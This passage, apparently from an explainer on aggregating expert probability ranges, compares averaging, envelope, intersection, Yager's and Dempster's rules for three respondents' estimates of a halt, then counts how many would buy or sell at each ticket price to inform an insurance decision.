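| Yager's rule, applied to all three at once | 1–19% |
| Dempster's rule | 1.2–2.4% |

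Averaging is easy to explain, and no single person controls the result. But it hides disagreement, since three people who all said 6–33% would produce the same average. The average range also includes 12%, which both Ada and Ben reject.

The envelope is the same as Cleo's own range, so it wouldn't change if Ada and Ben had never replied. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013), a study of how banks estimate losses, recommends the envelope when an analyst trusts that at least one estimate is right but doesn't know which. It warns that a single inconclusive opinion then determines the result. Removing answers of 0–100% doesn't solve this, because a very wide answer can also contain all the others.

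The opposite approach, keeping only the probabilities that everyone accepts, is suitable if all the experts are completely reliable. It fails here because Ada's and Ben's ranges don't overlap.

Dempster's rule gives a range that is narrower than any respondent's and far below any probability Ben considers possible. All three respondents would pay much more for the ticket against a halt than for the ticket on it, and the rule combines their opinions as if each came from separate evidence. The result implies that the group is almost certain there will be no halt, which the three answers don't support. It's the worst method in the table for a survey of people who share most of their evidence.

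An analyst can avoid choosing a combined range by counting how many people would trade at each price:

| Price of the ticket | Would buy | Would sell | Would do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 12% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 45% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Respondents disagree at any price where some would buy and others would sell. The last column shows their doubt. With 300 respondents, the analyst could draw the first two columns as curves, one falling and one rising.

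The table can also help with a decision. Suppose a company can insure itself against a halt for 12% of what the halt would cost. If it cares only about expected costs, insurance is worthwhile when the chance of a halt is above 12%. Ben would advise buying the insurance, Ada would advise against it, and Cleo couldn't say. If the insurance cost 5%, Ben would recommend it and neither of the others would object. If the company used the average range of 6–33%, it would conclude that the group recommends insurance at 5% and has no opinion at 12%.

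Counting trades doesn't show which two prices came from the same person. Ranges of 2–10%, 15–50% and 1–40% would produce the same table, but the least certain person would have a spread of 39 points instead of 49. The organisers can avoid this by publishing each person's pair of prices without names or employers. Analysts who need to combine answers about several events can then follow *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which draws one expert at random for each run of a simulation and uses all of that expert's estimates together. They would use Ada's prices for every event in a third of the runs, Ben's in another third and Cleo's in the rest.
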